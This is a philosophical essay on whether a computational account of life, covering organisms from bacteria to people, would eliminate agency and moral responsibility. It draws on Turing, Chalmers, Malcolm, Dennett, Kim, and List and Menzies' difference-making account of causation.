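# Whether a computational account of life would remove agency and moral responsibility

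## What does it mean to say that a living thing is a computation?

The computational account of life is the view that what organisms do, including deciding, is physical matter running computations. Its supporters apply it to everything from bacteria to people. Critics object that a computation only runs, so if people are computations, nobody really does anything or deserves blame for what happens. Much of this dispute restates the old one about free will and determinism, but the word "computation" changes parts of it, and those changes are easy to misjudge without exact definitions.

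Alan Turing's radio talk *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951) is an early statement of the problem. Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of computing machines in the 1930s, said that a suitably programmed digital computer could behave like a brain. He then raised a difficulty with this view. Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. Turing saw two ways to reconcile these facts. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will but nothing in their behaviour reveals it. In the second case, even a perfect imitation of a person would be "a mere sham". He did not know how anyone could decide between the two.

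His list omits the possibility that free will is a real capacity, one that shows in what a creature can do and that a determined system could have. Much of the later debate is about whether that makes sense.

### Computation, universality and implementation

A computation is a process that turns inputs and stored states into outputs by following rules, with or without a random element. The standard mathematical model is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* recounts that several logicians in the 1930s proposed quite different definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can calculate, and that all of them picked out the same set of functions. That agreement is a large part of why people trust the definition.

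Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can compute whatever any other Turing machine computes if given a description of it. Ordinary computers are also universal, within the limits of their time and memory. Turing used this universality to argue that if a brain is a machine whose behaviour one could in principle calculate, then a universal machine with enough storage can imitate it. He guessed that this would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one then running in Manchester.

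However, universal machines cannot compute everything. One can list all possible Turing machines in order, but there are too many functions from whole numbers to whole numbers to fit in any such list. So for most of these functions, no Turing machine exists that computes them.

All of this concerns abstract objects. Whether a particular physical system runs a particular computation is a separate question, called the problem of implementation. The philosopher David Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, answers that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. In the simplest case, the computation is a table of transitions of the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), meaning that a system in internal state S with input I goes to state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system implements the table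 if its physical states correspond to the states in the table and if being in the first state with that input *reliably causes* it to enter the next state and give that output. This must be true of every line of the table, including lines that never come up.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the word "causes" matters here. A rock lies in the morning sun and warms from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as "0" and the other two as "1", then on the loosest account of implementation the rock has computed the sequence 0101. On a causal account it has not, because the sun caused the warming, and being at T does not itself lead to T+1. When the rock cools back to T in the evening, it does not go on to T+1.

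Chalmers accepts that every physical system implements some trivial computation, but he denies that every system implements every computation. A computation with 1,000 parts, each with ten possible values, imposes at least 10<sup>1000</sup> separate conditions on how the system would behave, and an arbitrary object has practically no chance of meeting them. The claim that an organism runs some specific, complicated computation could therefore be false.

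### Three claims of different strength

"Organisms are computations" can mean at least three things, and people on both sides slide between them.

The weakest claim is that a computer can *simulate* an organism. Computers can also model rocks, rivers and planetary systems, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it does not follow that those things compute. Even a very accurate simulation of a person would not settle what causes the person to act, because software could also simulate an immaterial soul if the soul behaved regularly enough.

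A stronger claim is that organisms themselves compute, meaning that their internal states cause one another in the pattern that some computation specifies. On Chalmers's definition, this is true even of digestion. He points out, though, that the computation is not what makes it digestion, since a desktop computer running the same computation would not break down any food. An organism could therefore compute and also have many features that its computation alone would not give it.

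The strongest claim is that organisms, or some of the things they do, are *nothing over and above* computations. This is false of digestion, for the reason just given. Chalmers thinks it is nearly true of the mind, apart from what depends on a person's surroundings. He argues that a system would keep its mental properties if its parts were replaced but the pattern of causes among them stayed the same, whereas it would not still be a hurricane without wind and air. Suppose a surgeon swaps a person's neurons for silicon chips that respond to signals in the same way. If the person's experience changed, the person could never notice, because everything that leads to thoughts and remarks about experience would go on as before. Chalmers finds that absurd and concludes that the experience would not change.

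One may well doubt that running the right computation is enough for conscious experience. Deciding is an easier case, because what makes something a decision is largely its role in turning what a person believes and wants into action. If that role is all there is to deciding, then anything that runs the right computation makes decisions.

Simulating an organism on a computer does not threaten its agency. A problem arises if computation inside the organism moves its limbs, and the problem is most serious if deciding is nothing more than that computation, because then there seems to be no one left to direct the organism. The computational account of life makes this strongest claim, but only about behaviour and decisions, so it need not imply that a computer model of a cow would give milk.

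### The case for the strong claim

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a computer scientist and vice president at Google, argues in *What is Intelligence?* (2025) that "everything alive is a computer". He means that the core processes of life, replication and evolution, are computational, not that cows and bacteria are digital machines.

His argument begins with the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1940s asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. In von Neumann's answer, machine A reads a tape of instructions and builds whatever they describe, and machine B copies the tape. If the tape describes machines A and B, the whole assembly can make another of its kind, tape included. He worked this out before anyone knew the structure of DNA, and living cells turned out to have a similar division of labour. *In the Beginning, There Was Computation* (Nautilus, 2024) identifies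 DNA as the tape, the enzyme that copies DNA as machine B, and the ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions, as machine A.

Von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule and change state together, each responding only to itself and its neighbours. Pesavento, in *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, describes the first working version, which he and a colleague, R. Nobili, completed in 1994 with a slightly extended rule. Agüera y Arcas, in *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, says it has a body of 6,329 cells and an instruction tape of 145,315 cells, and takes 63 billion time steps to produce one copy. He also says it copied itself on a screen in 1994, which is too early. At a thousand steps a second, one copy takes about two years, and the builders had not watched a full cycle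 when they published. Simulation methods that were fast enough arrived in 2008.

The ribosome is Agüera y Arcas's best biological example of computation. It works through a chain of genetic letters three at a time. If the next three are CGA, it adds the amino acid arginine to the protein it is building; if they are UAG, it stops. He calls it a tiny computer, "albeit a stochastic one", meaning that chance plays a part. Heat constantly jostles its parts, each movement is random and reversible, and only a statistical bias carries the work forward. A human body has roughly 300 quintillion ribosomes running at once.

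Nautilus also describes an experiment in which researchers filled thousands of 64-byte tapes with random values. They repeatedly joined two tapes, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them again. At first almost nothing happened, since only 2.7 per cent of the bytes were valid instructions. After a few million rounds, tapes appeared that copied themselves, although nobody had written a copying program.

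In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas describes von Neumann's result as essentially a proof that "in order to replicate, you need to be a computer". This overstates the result, which shows that following instructions is enough for reproduction but not that it is necessary. Pesavento also reports von Neumann's remark that the constructor does not need a Turing machine among its parts. The constructor still follows rules, so it counts as a computation in the broad sense, but it need not be a universal computer. Pesavento further considers such machines poor models of living beings because they are rigidly deterministic and cannot tolerate faults. Randomised ribosomes partly answer that objection. Biological objections to the whole picture include the argument in Witte (2026), *Computation as Organisation*,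 that living systems persist and adapt without any symbolic instructions.

The gap is larger for questions about agency. Copying is different from deciding, so even if every ribosome in a person's body runs a program, it does not follow that the person's choice of career is one. To get from cells to choices, Nautilus uses a shorter variant of the silicon-chip argument. The argument is that if a computer running a faithful model of a neuron replaced that neuron, the rest of the brain would work as before. It then extends the replacement to a million neurons, and finally to all of them. This depends on the model being faithful, meaning that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron contributes. Chalmers defends that assumption by arguing that nothing in known physics suggests otherwise. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody has yet shown it in a laboratory for a human decision.

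### A bacterium swimming towards sugar

For example, the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating long, thin filaments called flagella. When they all turn one way, the cell runs roughly straight. When some of them reverse, it tumbles on the spot and sets off in a new, more or less random direction. It cannot steer towards anything, but it can change how often it tumbles.

The *input* is the amount of sugar that its surface receptors are detecting now. The *memory* is a set of chemical tags on those receptors, which the cell adds and removes with a lag of a few seconds, so that the tags record how much sugar there was a moment ago. The *rule* compares the two. The *output* is a signal to the motors that makes a tumble more or less likely. With only two sugar levels, the whole thing fits in a small table:

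| Memory (a moment ago) | Input (now) | Output | New memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | tumble rarely | high |
| high | high | tumble at the usual rate | high |
| low | low | tumble at the usual rate | low |
| high | low | tumble more often | low |

The real cell works with graded levels, but the principle is the same. Runs that happen to lead towards sugar last longer than runs that lead away, so over many runs the cell drifts up the gradient. It does this without representing where the sugar is.

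Each line of the table has the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), except that the output is partly random, and Chalmers notes that his definition extends to machines of that kind. The tags and receptors cause the motors to behave this way, and would have done so if the sugar had been somewhere else. So the cell passes the test that the rock failed. A wheeled toy with a light sensor could follow the same table and move towards lamps. It would perform the same computation as the bacterium but would not digest anything. The cell as a whole is therefore more than this computation, although its way of finding sugar may not be.

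A biochemist can explain every tumble a bacterium makes without using the words "food" or "wants". Yet "it is looking for sugar" is also a good description, and it helps predict where the cell will be in a minute. The problem of agency at its smallest scale is whether that description refers to something real or is only a convenient way of talking. On the computational account, people have far more inputs, memory and rules than a bacterium, but nothing different in kind.

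### Why a computed process need not be a determined one

Turing worried about a machine whose behaviour is completely determined, but being computed is different from being determined. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. It neither implies nor follows from the claim that organisms compute.

A computation can use chance, as the bacterium does. Agüera y Arcas mentions that Turing insisted on a random-number instruction for the Ferranti Mark I, a computer he helped to design in 1951. In the radio talk, Turing suggested that a roulette wheel or a supply of radium could give a machine the appearance of free will, but added that this would not solve the main problem of how to program it to think. Some steps of a useful procedure can be random, but not all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a purely random process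 computes nothing, since nobody could use it to work out the answer to a given problem.

A determined process can also be uncomputable. In an imaginary world, a law could fix whether a lamp flashes at each second of the future, and the pattern of flashes could follow one of the many functions that no Turing machine can compute. That world would have only one possible future, yet no program could generate the flashes. The example is fanciful, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some physical theories allow equations with computable starting values and uncomputable solutions. No one knows whether nature contains such a case.

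Evidence that the universe is indeterministic would therefore not refute the computational account, and people could still be determined if they were not computations. The computational account does involve mechanism, the thesis that every movement of an organism has a complete physical explanation that mentions no purposes. A tumble can have such an explanation even if one step is that the motor reversed by chance. Most of the threat to agency comes from mechanism, and chance does little to reduce it.

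### Agency, responsibility and the positions on free will

Agency is the capacity to act towards goals based on how one represents things to be. Effective agency also requires that the agent's own beliefs, aims and choices make a difference to what happens. A child in the back of a car with a toy steering wheel illustrates the difference. The child sees the road bend left, wants to go left and turns the wheel left, and the car goes left. The car would have gone left anyway, because the parent in front was driving. In *Free Will*, Weissman draws a similar contrast when he asks whether people merely carry forward old energies and trajectories or "redirect the causal tide for reasons of our own".

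People are morally responsible for an act when it is appropriate to praise or blame them for it. We might blame people because blame deters or teaches, but we might also think they deserve it. Basic desert means deserving blame or punishment just for having knowingly done wrong, whatever good or harm the blame or punishment does. For example, suppose a swindler is about to die alone, and blame can neither reform the swindler nor warn anyone else. If the swindler still deserves blame, that is basic desert. The computational account seems to threaten this kind of responsibility most.

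Philosophers divide into three broad camps here:

- Compatibilism holds that free will and responsibility can exist even if determinism or mechanism is true; one essay in this vein, Reducing Suffering's *Why Free Will Is Not an Illusion*, extends free will in varying degrees to animals and robots.
- Libertarianism, which in this debate has nothing to do with politics, holds that people have free will and that it requires determinism to be false, since, as The Information Philosopher's *Free Will* puts the idea, indeterminism is what makes it possible.
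- Free-will scepticism holds that nobody has the free will needed to deserve blame or punishment.

### The argument against agency

With these terms in place, one can set out the critics' argument step by step.

1. Everything an organism does, including its deciding, is the running of a computation by physical matter.
2. When matter runs a computation, physical states and physical laws, perhaps with some chance, bring about every step and every output.
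3. If physical states, laws and chance bring about everything an organism does, the organism has no effective agency.
4. Without effective agency, nobody deserves blame or punishment in the basic sense.
5. Therefore no organism, people included, deserves blame or punishment in the basic sense.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. Those who think that organisms are not computations deny premise 1. Compatibilists usually reject premise 3. Libertarians can deny premise 1 or 2, or accept both and look for freedom in the randomness that premise 2 allows. Sceptics accept the conclusion, though some have other arguments for it.

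Premise 3 is the key step, and it is far from obvious. The bacterium's memory clearly affects where it goes, and a person's beliefs and aims would seem to affect what the person does in the same way. Critics give three reasons to think they do not, each about a different part of the definition of effective agency.

*Reasons do not cause actions.* If the chemistry of nerves and muscles completely explains why an arm went up, the person's reason for raising it seems to explain nothing further. The person would be like the child with the toy wheel, whose beliefs and aims match the movement but do not produce it. This objection depends only on the action having a complete mechanistic explanation, so adding chance to the computation does not answer it.

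*No alternative is open.* A computation without a random element can produce only one output from a given set of rules, stored states and input. If all but one of a person's options were impossible from the start, taking the remaining one hardly looks like a choice. If a random element makes other outcomes possible, chance determines which of them happens, and the person does not seem to gain any control.

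*The source lies outside the agent.* Even if a person's beliefs and aims produce the action, and other actions were possible, those beliefs and aims have their source outside the person. Genes, upbringing and circumstance supplied the rules and the first stored states, and everything since has come from applying those rules to input from the world. A bacterium did not choose its rule for tumbling. On this view, a thief did not choose the rule behind the theft either, or chose it only by following earlier rules that the thief had not chosen.

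## If the mechanism explains every movement, do the creature's reasons do anything?

In his 1874 lecture *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History*, the English biologist Thomas Henry Huxley told a scientific meeting in Belfast that animals are conscious automata. He relied heavily on evidence from frogs. A frog that has lost the front part of its brain will sit still, but it swims if dropped in water and climbs to keep its balance if the hand it sits on slowly tilts. Even a frog whose legs are connected only to its spinal cord will wipe acid off its skin with one leg, and will use the other if someone holds the first one down. Huxley doubted that such frogs felt anything. Since nerves alone could produce movements so well suited to a purpose, he inferred that consciousness has no effect on what an intact animal does. He compared it to a locomotive's steam whistle, which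 the engine powers but which doesn't affect how the engine runs.

Huxley thought that in people, too, the feeling of willing an act is a sign of the brain state that causes the act, and that the feeling itself causes nothing. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. Huxley still thought people had free will, because they can often do as they like, and he thought "free will" could not sensibly mean more than that.

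The American psychologist William James replied in *Are We Automata?* (1879) and again in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He pointed out that what harms animals usually hurts and what helps them usually feels good. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection explains this pattern, since an animal that enjoyed being burned would soon die. If feelings have no effect, selection could not have matched them to harm and benefit, and burning could just as well have felt pleasant and breathing painful.

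A follower of Huxley can answer that evolution keeps many useless by-products. Blood is red because of the molecule that carries oxygen, and the redness does nothing for the circulation. But that would only explain why feelings exist, and James was asking why pleasure generally accompanies what helps an organism and pain what harms it. His is a good argument against the view that the mind is a by-product separate from the brain's own processes. It does not count against mechanism, because if a pain is a brain process, then selection for the process is also selection for the pain. So James leaves open whether an organism's wants and beliefs could have effects in a body that physics fully explains.

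### The man on the ladder

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, argued that a creature's reasons could do nothing if a mechanism explained its every movement. He imagined a finished science of the nervous system, with laws of the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m". These laws would explain every movement that no outside force produces, including those of someone playing chess or hailing a taxi, without mentioning wants, aims or intentions.

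Malcolm compared this with an everyday explanation: a man climbs a ladder because the wind has blown his hat onto a roof and he wants it back. This explanation relies on the principle that if someone wants something and believes that a certain act is necessary to get it, they will do it unless something interferes. Malcolm held that the principle is true because of what "want" means. If the man has a ladder, fears nothing and faces no other obstacle, but stays on the ground, then he does not really want his hat. Neural laws are different, since only observation could establish them. No discovery about nerves could therefore prove the everyday principle false. It could only show that the principle never applies to anyone, and Malcolm thought that a complete neural theory would show this.

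1. The man's neural state, together with the laws, is sufficient for his movements up the ladder.
2. So he would have moved in exactly this way even if he had not wanted his hat.
3. A want causes a movement only if the movement would not have happened without the want.
4. So wanting his hat did not cause his movements.
5. The theory covers all movements, so nobody's wants or intentions ever cause any movement.

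The argument depends almost entirely on the step from 1 to 2, and Malcolm considered three ways of blocking it. One is to say that the man's intention *is* the neural state, so that without the intention there would have been no such state and no climbing. Malcolm replied that it makes no sense to look for an intention at a place in the brain, and that nobody could explain how two such different properties could be one. This reply is weak, because the temperature of a gas and the average energy of its molecules also seem like different properties, and physicists found that they are the same.

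An epiphenomenalist might say that one neural state causes both the intention and the climbing, so if the intention had been missing, its cause would have been too. Malcolm answered that if only a law of nature connects intentions with acts, there could be people who always do the opposite of what they intend, which he considered absurd. Malcolm's objection here is better, and it resembles James's. A behaviourist might say that intending to climb consists in showing signs of it and then climbing. But people sometimes intend to climb and then stop because they think they will look ridiculous.

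Malcolm also illustrated this result with an example. A man turns a knob and a door opens, but a hidden motor, unconnected to the knob, opened it at that moment, so he did not open the door. If another motor turned the knob, he did not turn the knob either. He can still insist that he moved his hand, until the neural theory explains that movement too.

The two cases are less alike than they look. The man gets no credit for the door opening because the motor would have opened it whatever he did. Nothing in the example shows that his nerves would have moved his hand whatever he wanted.

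### Could anyone assert that mechanism is true?

Malcolm concluded that nobody can consistently assert mechanism, though he did not conclude that it is false. To assert something is to utter a sentence intentionally, and he had argued that if mechanism is true, nobody does anything intentionally. Anyone who asserts mechanism is therefore a counterexample to it. He compared this with the sentence "I am unconscious", which I cannot truthfully assert, although someone else can assert it of me. But nobody can assert mechanism without making an exception for themselves. Malcolm added that nobody could hold the view on rational grounds either, because mechanism would also make it impossible to believe or say anything for a reason.

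In *Mechanism and Responsibility*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1973) offered the mechanist a motto: "One cannot speak, therefore one must be silent." He asked how a mechanist could follow a motto, or accept its "therefore".

Even if the argument works, it shows little about the world. Malcolm accepted that mechanism is consistent and that the universe might have contained only organisms whose movements a mechanistic theory explains. He also thought scientists ought to be able to confirm the theory, and he called the resulting conflict a "harsh, and perhaps insoluble, antinomy".

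The argument can also be reversed, since people plainly do assert things. If Malcolm is right that a complete neural explanation would make assertion impossible, then anyone can rule out a large part of future neuroscience just by observing that people make assertions. That seems far too easy, so it is more reasonable to doubt the premise that neural explanations exclude intentions.

The point about rational grounds has a similar weakness. Dennett gives the example of a desk calculator used to multiply 18 by 6. Its circuits force it to display 108, but that is no reason to doubt the answer. A mechanism can be built so that its circuits force it to do what the evidence supports. If brains are like this, a person can believe something because of physical causes and still have good grounds for it.

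In a postscript, Malcolm admitted that he had not really proved that a neural explanation and an explanation by purposes cannot both be complete. Sounds stopped seeming like speech to him when he thought of them as having neural causes, especially if he imagined a technician controlling them. He wondered whether a misleading picture was responsible for this impression.

His own example of a boy running after a ball suggests that it was. In it, a technician predicts the boy's movements, or even controls them, without regard to where the ball is. A controlled boy would run the same way even if the ball had rolled elsewhere, but an ordinary boy would not, because light from the ball affects his eyes and brain, which then moves his legs. Both boys have neural causes for every step, but only the ordinary boy's steps depend on seeing the ball and wanting it.

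### The argument that the mind has nothing left to do

Malcolm wrote about nerves, but the same worry arises for computation. In *Machines That Think?*, the biologist Stuart Kauffman (2015) applies it to any system that obeys classical physics, whether it consists of billiard balls, neurons or the parts of a Turing machine. The current state of such a system fully determines the next one, so in his view the mind has nothing to do and no way to do it. He takes this as a reason to look for the mind in quantum physics.

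His argument assumes that the mind is not part of the current state. The bacterium's memory of how much sugar there was a moment ago is part of its current state, and it helps determine whether the cell tumbles. It would be strange to say that the memory has no effect because the state already determines what the cell does. If a person's beliefs and wants are part of the brain's state in a similar way, they help determine what happens next.

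The philosopher Jaegwon Kim found a way to press the objection even if beliefs and wants do depend on the brain. He took up the question of the ladder again in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*, an essay first published in 1989, and later developed what philosophers call the exclusion argument. The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies turn it into an argument about free will. The version in List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, has four premises:

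1. An action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it.
2. Anything that has a cause also has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
3. Mental states are not identical to physical states but *supervene* on them, which means that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference.
4. If something has a sufficient physical cause, it has no other cause at the same time, except in cases of overdetermination, as when two assassins happen to shoot the same victim at once.

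It follows that no action is free. Suppose that a woman's desire for coffee causes her to order one. By premise 2, a physical state of her brain is sufficient for the same movements. By premise 3, her desire is not identical to that state. The desire and the brain state are not independent causes, as two assassins would be, because the brain state guarantees the desire. So by premise 4, her desire does not cause her to order the coffee after all.

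*What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) recounts that Kim took it for granted that mental states such as desires are causes, and so rejected premise 3. If the desire is the brain state, there is only one cause, so there is no separate mental cause to exclude.

This reply is awkward for the computational account of life. The bacterium and the wheeled toy can run the same computation with different parts, so a state of that computation cannot be identical to a state of the bacterium's molecules. List and Menzies similarly argue that different brain states can realise the same intention, so they keep premise 3 and reject premise 4.

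### Sufficient causes and necessary ones

The philosopher Alvin Goldman found the gap in Malcolm's argument soon after it appeared. He agreed that, except in cases of overdetermination, a desire can cause a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it. But he denied that a neural state sufficient for the movement makes the desire unnecessary.

An example that doesn't involve brains makes the logic easier to see. Suppose that a fairground ride admits only people taller than 1.4 metres, and a girl who is exactly 1.52 metres tall gets on. Her exact height is sufficient for getting on. It does not follow that she would have got on even if she had not been taller than 1.4 metres, because then she would not have been 1.52 metres tall either.

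The man on the ladder may be in the same situation. If his wanting the hat depends on his brain, we cannot remove the want without changing his brain. *Agents, Mechanisms, and Other Minds*, another reply to Malcolm, argues that if the man had not wanted his hat, certain events in his brain would not have happened, and his arms and legs would not have moved as they did. A neural explanation can leave out the word "want" without showing that the want was irrelevant.

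Step 2 of Malcolm's argument therefore does not follow from step 1. It would follow if wants could vary while the brain stayed the same, as on Huxley's picture of the mind, but a mechanist need not accept that picture. Goldman's reply shows that the desire could be necessary for the movement, which is all that Malcolm's own standard for causes requires. But the reply does not answer Kim's premise 4, which excludes the desire as a cause even if the man would have stayed on the ground without it.

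### Dennett on arguments, wasps and calculators

Dennett suggested that physical explanations seem to replace explanations by reasons because we are tempted to generalise from cases where they do. In one example, someone appears to aim a kick at another person, but a doctor finds that an epileptic discharge in the brain contracted the leg muscles. We stop looking for a motive and stop blaming the kicker. In another example, a man never says the word "father". A psychoanalyst suspects hidden hatred and a neighbour suspects a bet, until a surgeon finds a tiny lesion in the speech centre of his brain.

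Dennett thinks the examples mislead because the physical explanations in them are short. A single lesion or discharge explains the behaviour without involving anything the person believes or wants. If a scientist instead wrote twenty volumes on how someone's brain controls their behaviour, including how it responds to evidence, we could not conclude that the person's beliefs and wants played no part. We also tend to give physical explanations when something has broken down, so we associate them with breakdown.

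Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting a chess-playing computer. From the *physical stance*, one traces electricity through the circuits, which would work in principle but take an absurd amount of work. From the *design stance*, one reads the program and assumes that the machine will run it properly. From the *intentional stance*, one asks what a sensible player would do with the computer's information and goals. By 1973, designers of self-improving programs already had to play against them this way, because they could no longer follow the details. All three methods can be used to predict the same machine, so success with one does not refute the others.

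Dennett holds that arguments are themselves causes, since they move air, vibrate eardrums and have complicated effects in the listener's brain. He is replying to philosophers who said that we can argue against a reason but not against a chain of causes. Even if someone's act had a complete physical cause, another person might still have been able to talk them out of it, because an argument beforehand would have changed the causes. The key question is whether an input has its effect *as information*. If I creep up behind you and shout "flinch, please!", you will flinch because of the noise, not because you understood my request and agreed to it.

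Dennett also considers a surgeon who implants a belief in a man named Tom. After the operation, Tom tells people at a party that he has an older brother in Cleveland. Someone asks the brother's name, and Tom has no answer. If he is still rational, he remembers that he was an only child and drops the belief. If he keeps insisting on it despite everything he knows, his ability to weigh evidence has been damaged, and Dennett would not hold him responsible for acting on it. The belief has a physical cause in both cases, but only in the first can Tom still correct it.

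The digger wasp *Sphex* shows that a creature's behaviour can look more responsive than it is. The wasp leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect it, and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. Dennett accepts that any finite mechanism, including a human brain, must be rigid like this in some situations. He infers that people are imperfectly rational, which we already knew, not that they never act for reasons.

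This explains well why lesions excuse people and ordinary brain activity does not, but it does less to answer Kim. Dennett deliberately avoids asking whether an intention could be identical to a physical state. He says the usefulness of the intentional stance is a practical matter that does not depend on whether the object really has beliefs. A critic can agree that talk of reasons is useful and still hold that the physical states do all the causing.

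### Causes as difference-makers

List and Menzies meet this criticism by asking what a cause is. In List and Menzies, *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, the answer is that a cause is something that makes a difference to its effect. They state this with two counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen in other circumstances. C is a difference-making cause of E if both are true:

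- If C were present, E would be present (C □→ E).
- If C were absent, E would be absent (not-C □→ not-E).

The box-and-arrow symbol means that the claim holds in all the closest possible situations, including ones that differ slightly from what actually happened. The first condition rules out causes that are too vague, and the second rules out causes that are too specific. Suppose a drug cures an illness at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, and the available doses are 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200. A patient takes 150 and recovers. "More than 50 milligrams" is too vague, since 100 would have failed, and "exactly 150 milligrams" is too specific, since 200 would also have worked. The difference-making cause is "at least 150 milligrams".

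A sufficient condition need not be a cause in this sense. Taking contraceptive pills is sufficient for a man not to get pregnant, but it makes no difference to whether he does.

A sealed flask breaks because the water in it boils. The *microstate* is the complete physical state at one moment, meaning the exact position and motion of every molecule. That microstate is sufficient for the break. But if the molecules had been arranged slightly differently and the water had still boiled, the flask would still have broken. So the microstate fails the second condition, while boiling satisfies both.

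List and Menzies think that intentions are usually like boiling. They use recordings that the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and his colleagues made of single neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. Many different sequences of individual firings produce the same average rates. If the exact sequence had been different but the monkey had still intended to reach for the same piece of fruit, it would presumably have done so. Without that intention, it would not have reached for the fruit, so only the intention passes the test, not the exact sequence.

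On this account Kim's premise 4 is false, because an exact brain state can be sufficient for an action while the intention is its difference-making cause. Difference-making also distinguishes having effective agency from only appearing to have it. The child with the toy steering wheel lacked effective agency because the car would have turned left whatever the child did. The man whose door had a hidden motor lacked it too.

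List and Menzies also use it against neuroscientists who conclude from brain recordings that free will is an illusion. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet found that brain activity leading to a movement begins several hundred milliseconds before the moment people say they became aware of intending to move. Later researchers used brain scans to predict, seven to ten seconds ahead, which of two actions people would choose. These results matter for how much of deciding is conscious. But an early signal that predicts an action does not show that the later intention makes no difference, since the signal may work by producing the intention. Showing that would require evidence that people would have acted the same way without the intention.

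### A chess program's threatened queen

A chess program is a useful test case because we can say exactly what happens in both its hardware and its software. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that we can describe a computer as electricity flowing through microchips or as running intelligible software, and that engineers need the second description. The question is which description identifies what the program's move depends on.

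Suppose a simple program is playing White, and a black bishop attacks its queen. The program keeps a record of the board in memory, with one memory cell for each square on which a black bishop might stand. A cell at about 1.1 volts means that there is a bishop there, and a cell near zero means that there is not. The circuits ignore small variations. From this record the program works out that its queen is threatened, and it moves the queen to safety. If there were no threat, it would castle. Here is what happens if we change one thing and leave the rest of the game alone:

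| Change | Does the program register a threat? | Move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Queen retreats |
| The bishop's cell is at 1.08 volts instead of 1.10 | Yes | Queen retreats |
| The same program runs on a computer with different chips | Yes | Queen retreats |
| The bishop attacks from another square on the same diagonal | Yes | Queen retreats |
| The bishop stands where it attacks nothing | No | White castles |
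| The bishop's cell drops to 0.05 volts by accident | No | White castles |

The move follows the state "queen threatened" in every row. The queen also retreats at 1.08 volts and on a machine whose voltages are all different, so the move does not follow the exact voltage. In the last row, changing a single voltage does change the move, but it does so by stopping the program from registering the bishop, which changes the high-level state too. Someone who wanted to predict or influence the program's play would do better to check whether it registers a threat than to measure any one cell.

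"Queen threatened" is a feature of how the machine's memory is arranged, and the machine's behaviour depends on that feature. This requires no gap in the physics, since electricity explains every step in every row and the program is fully deterministic. If deciding is a computation, as the computational account claims, then a person's beliefs and wants could affect their movements in the same way.

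### What remains in dispute

The example also shows how a low-level state can pass the test. Suppose the queen has two equally good squares to escape to, and the program chooses between them by checking whether the last digit of its internal clock is odd or even. The threat explains why the queen moved, but not why it went to one square rather than the other. The digit is the difference-maker for the choice of square, because changing it from odd to even, with the threat unchanged, would have sent the queen to the other square.

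Suppose that an intention is a difference-making cause of an action. List and Menzies prove that the exact neural state that realises the intention is also a difference-making cause only if the action would not have happened in any of the closest situations where a different neural state realised the same intention. They call such causal relations *realisation-sensitive*. They expect that most causal relations involving intentions are insensitive, in which case the intention is the cause and the exact neural state is not. It is also possible for only the neural state to be the cause. If a monkey made a very specific movement only when one particular pattern of firing occurred, and not whenever it had the corresponding intention, then the pattern would be the cause. Whether a creature's reasons make a difference is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may vary from one action to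 another.

A less detailed physical description can often pass the test too. The average firing rates in Andersen's monkeys are physical facts, and if they correspond to the intention in all the relevant situations, they make the same difference as the intention. So the test shows that the most detailed description of the brain is often the wrong place to look for a cause, not that mental causes override physical ones. That is enough to answer the claim that reasons do nothing.

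The test also depends on which situations count as close, such as whether a different voltage would have been 1.08 volts or zero. List and Menzies assume small changes, so the same intention or threat is still there in a slightly different form. Scientists usually treat causes above the level of physics this way, but a critic can say that this assumption builds the desired answer into the test.

The deeper disagreement is about whether making a difference is enough for causation. Weslake's *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion* separates two principles. The first is that if a neural state is sufficient for an effect, the mental state is not a cause of it. The second is that the neural state and the mental state cannot both be causes of the effect. List and Menzies reject the first and show that the second holds in some systems but not in others. Kim would not have accepted this as a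 refutation, because he thought of causation as production, as when one billiard ball sets another moving. On that view, the exact physical state could still produce the movement by itself, and the intention would only be a reliable sign of the movement.

List and Menzies reply that nobody has explained clearly what production is, whereas controlled experiments test for difference-making. Blame gives another reason to prefer difference-making. A gardener who agrees to water a neighbour's plants and forgets does not push the plants or transmit anything to them, yet they die because the gardener didn't water them. We blame people for such neglect, but nobody could be responsible for it if responsibility required production.

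This defence works best for beliefs, wants and intentions, which we identify largely by what they do. It works less well for conscious feelings, which were Huxley's subject. Suppose a pain could in principle be removed while everything in the brain stayed the same. If such a situation counts as close to the actual one, the person would still wince without the pain, so the pain fails the test. If the brain is different in every close situation without the pain, the pain passes. We can silence a locomotive's whistle and see that the train still runs, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent experiment with a feeling.

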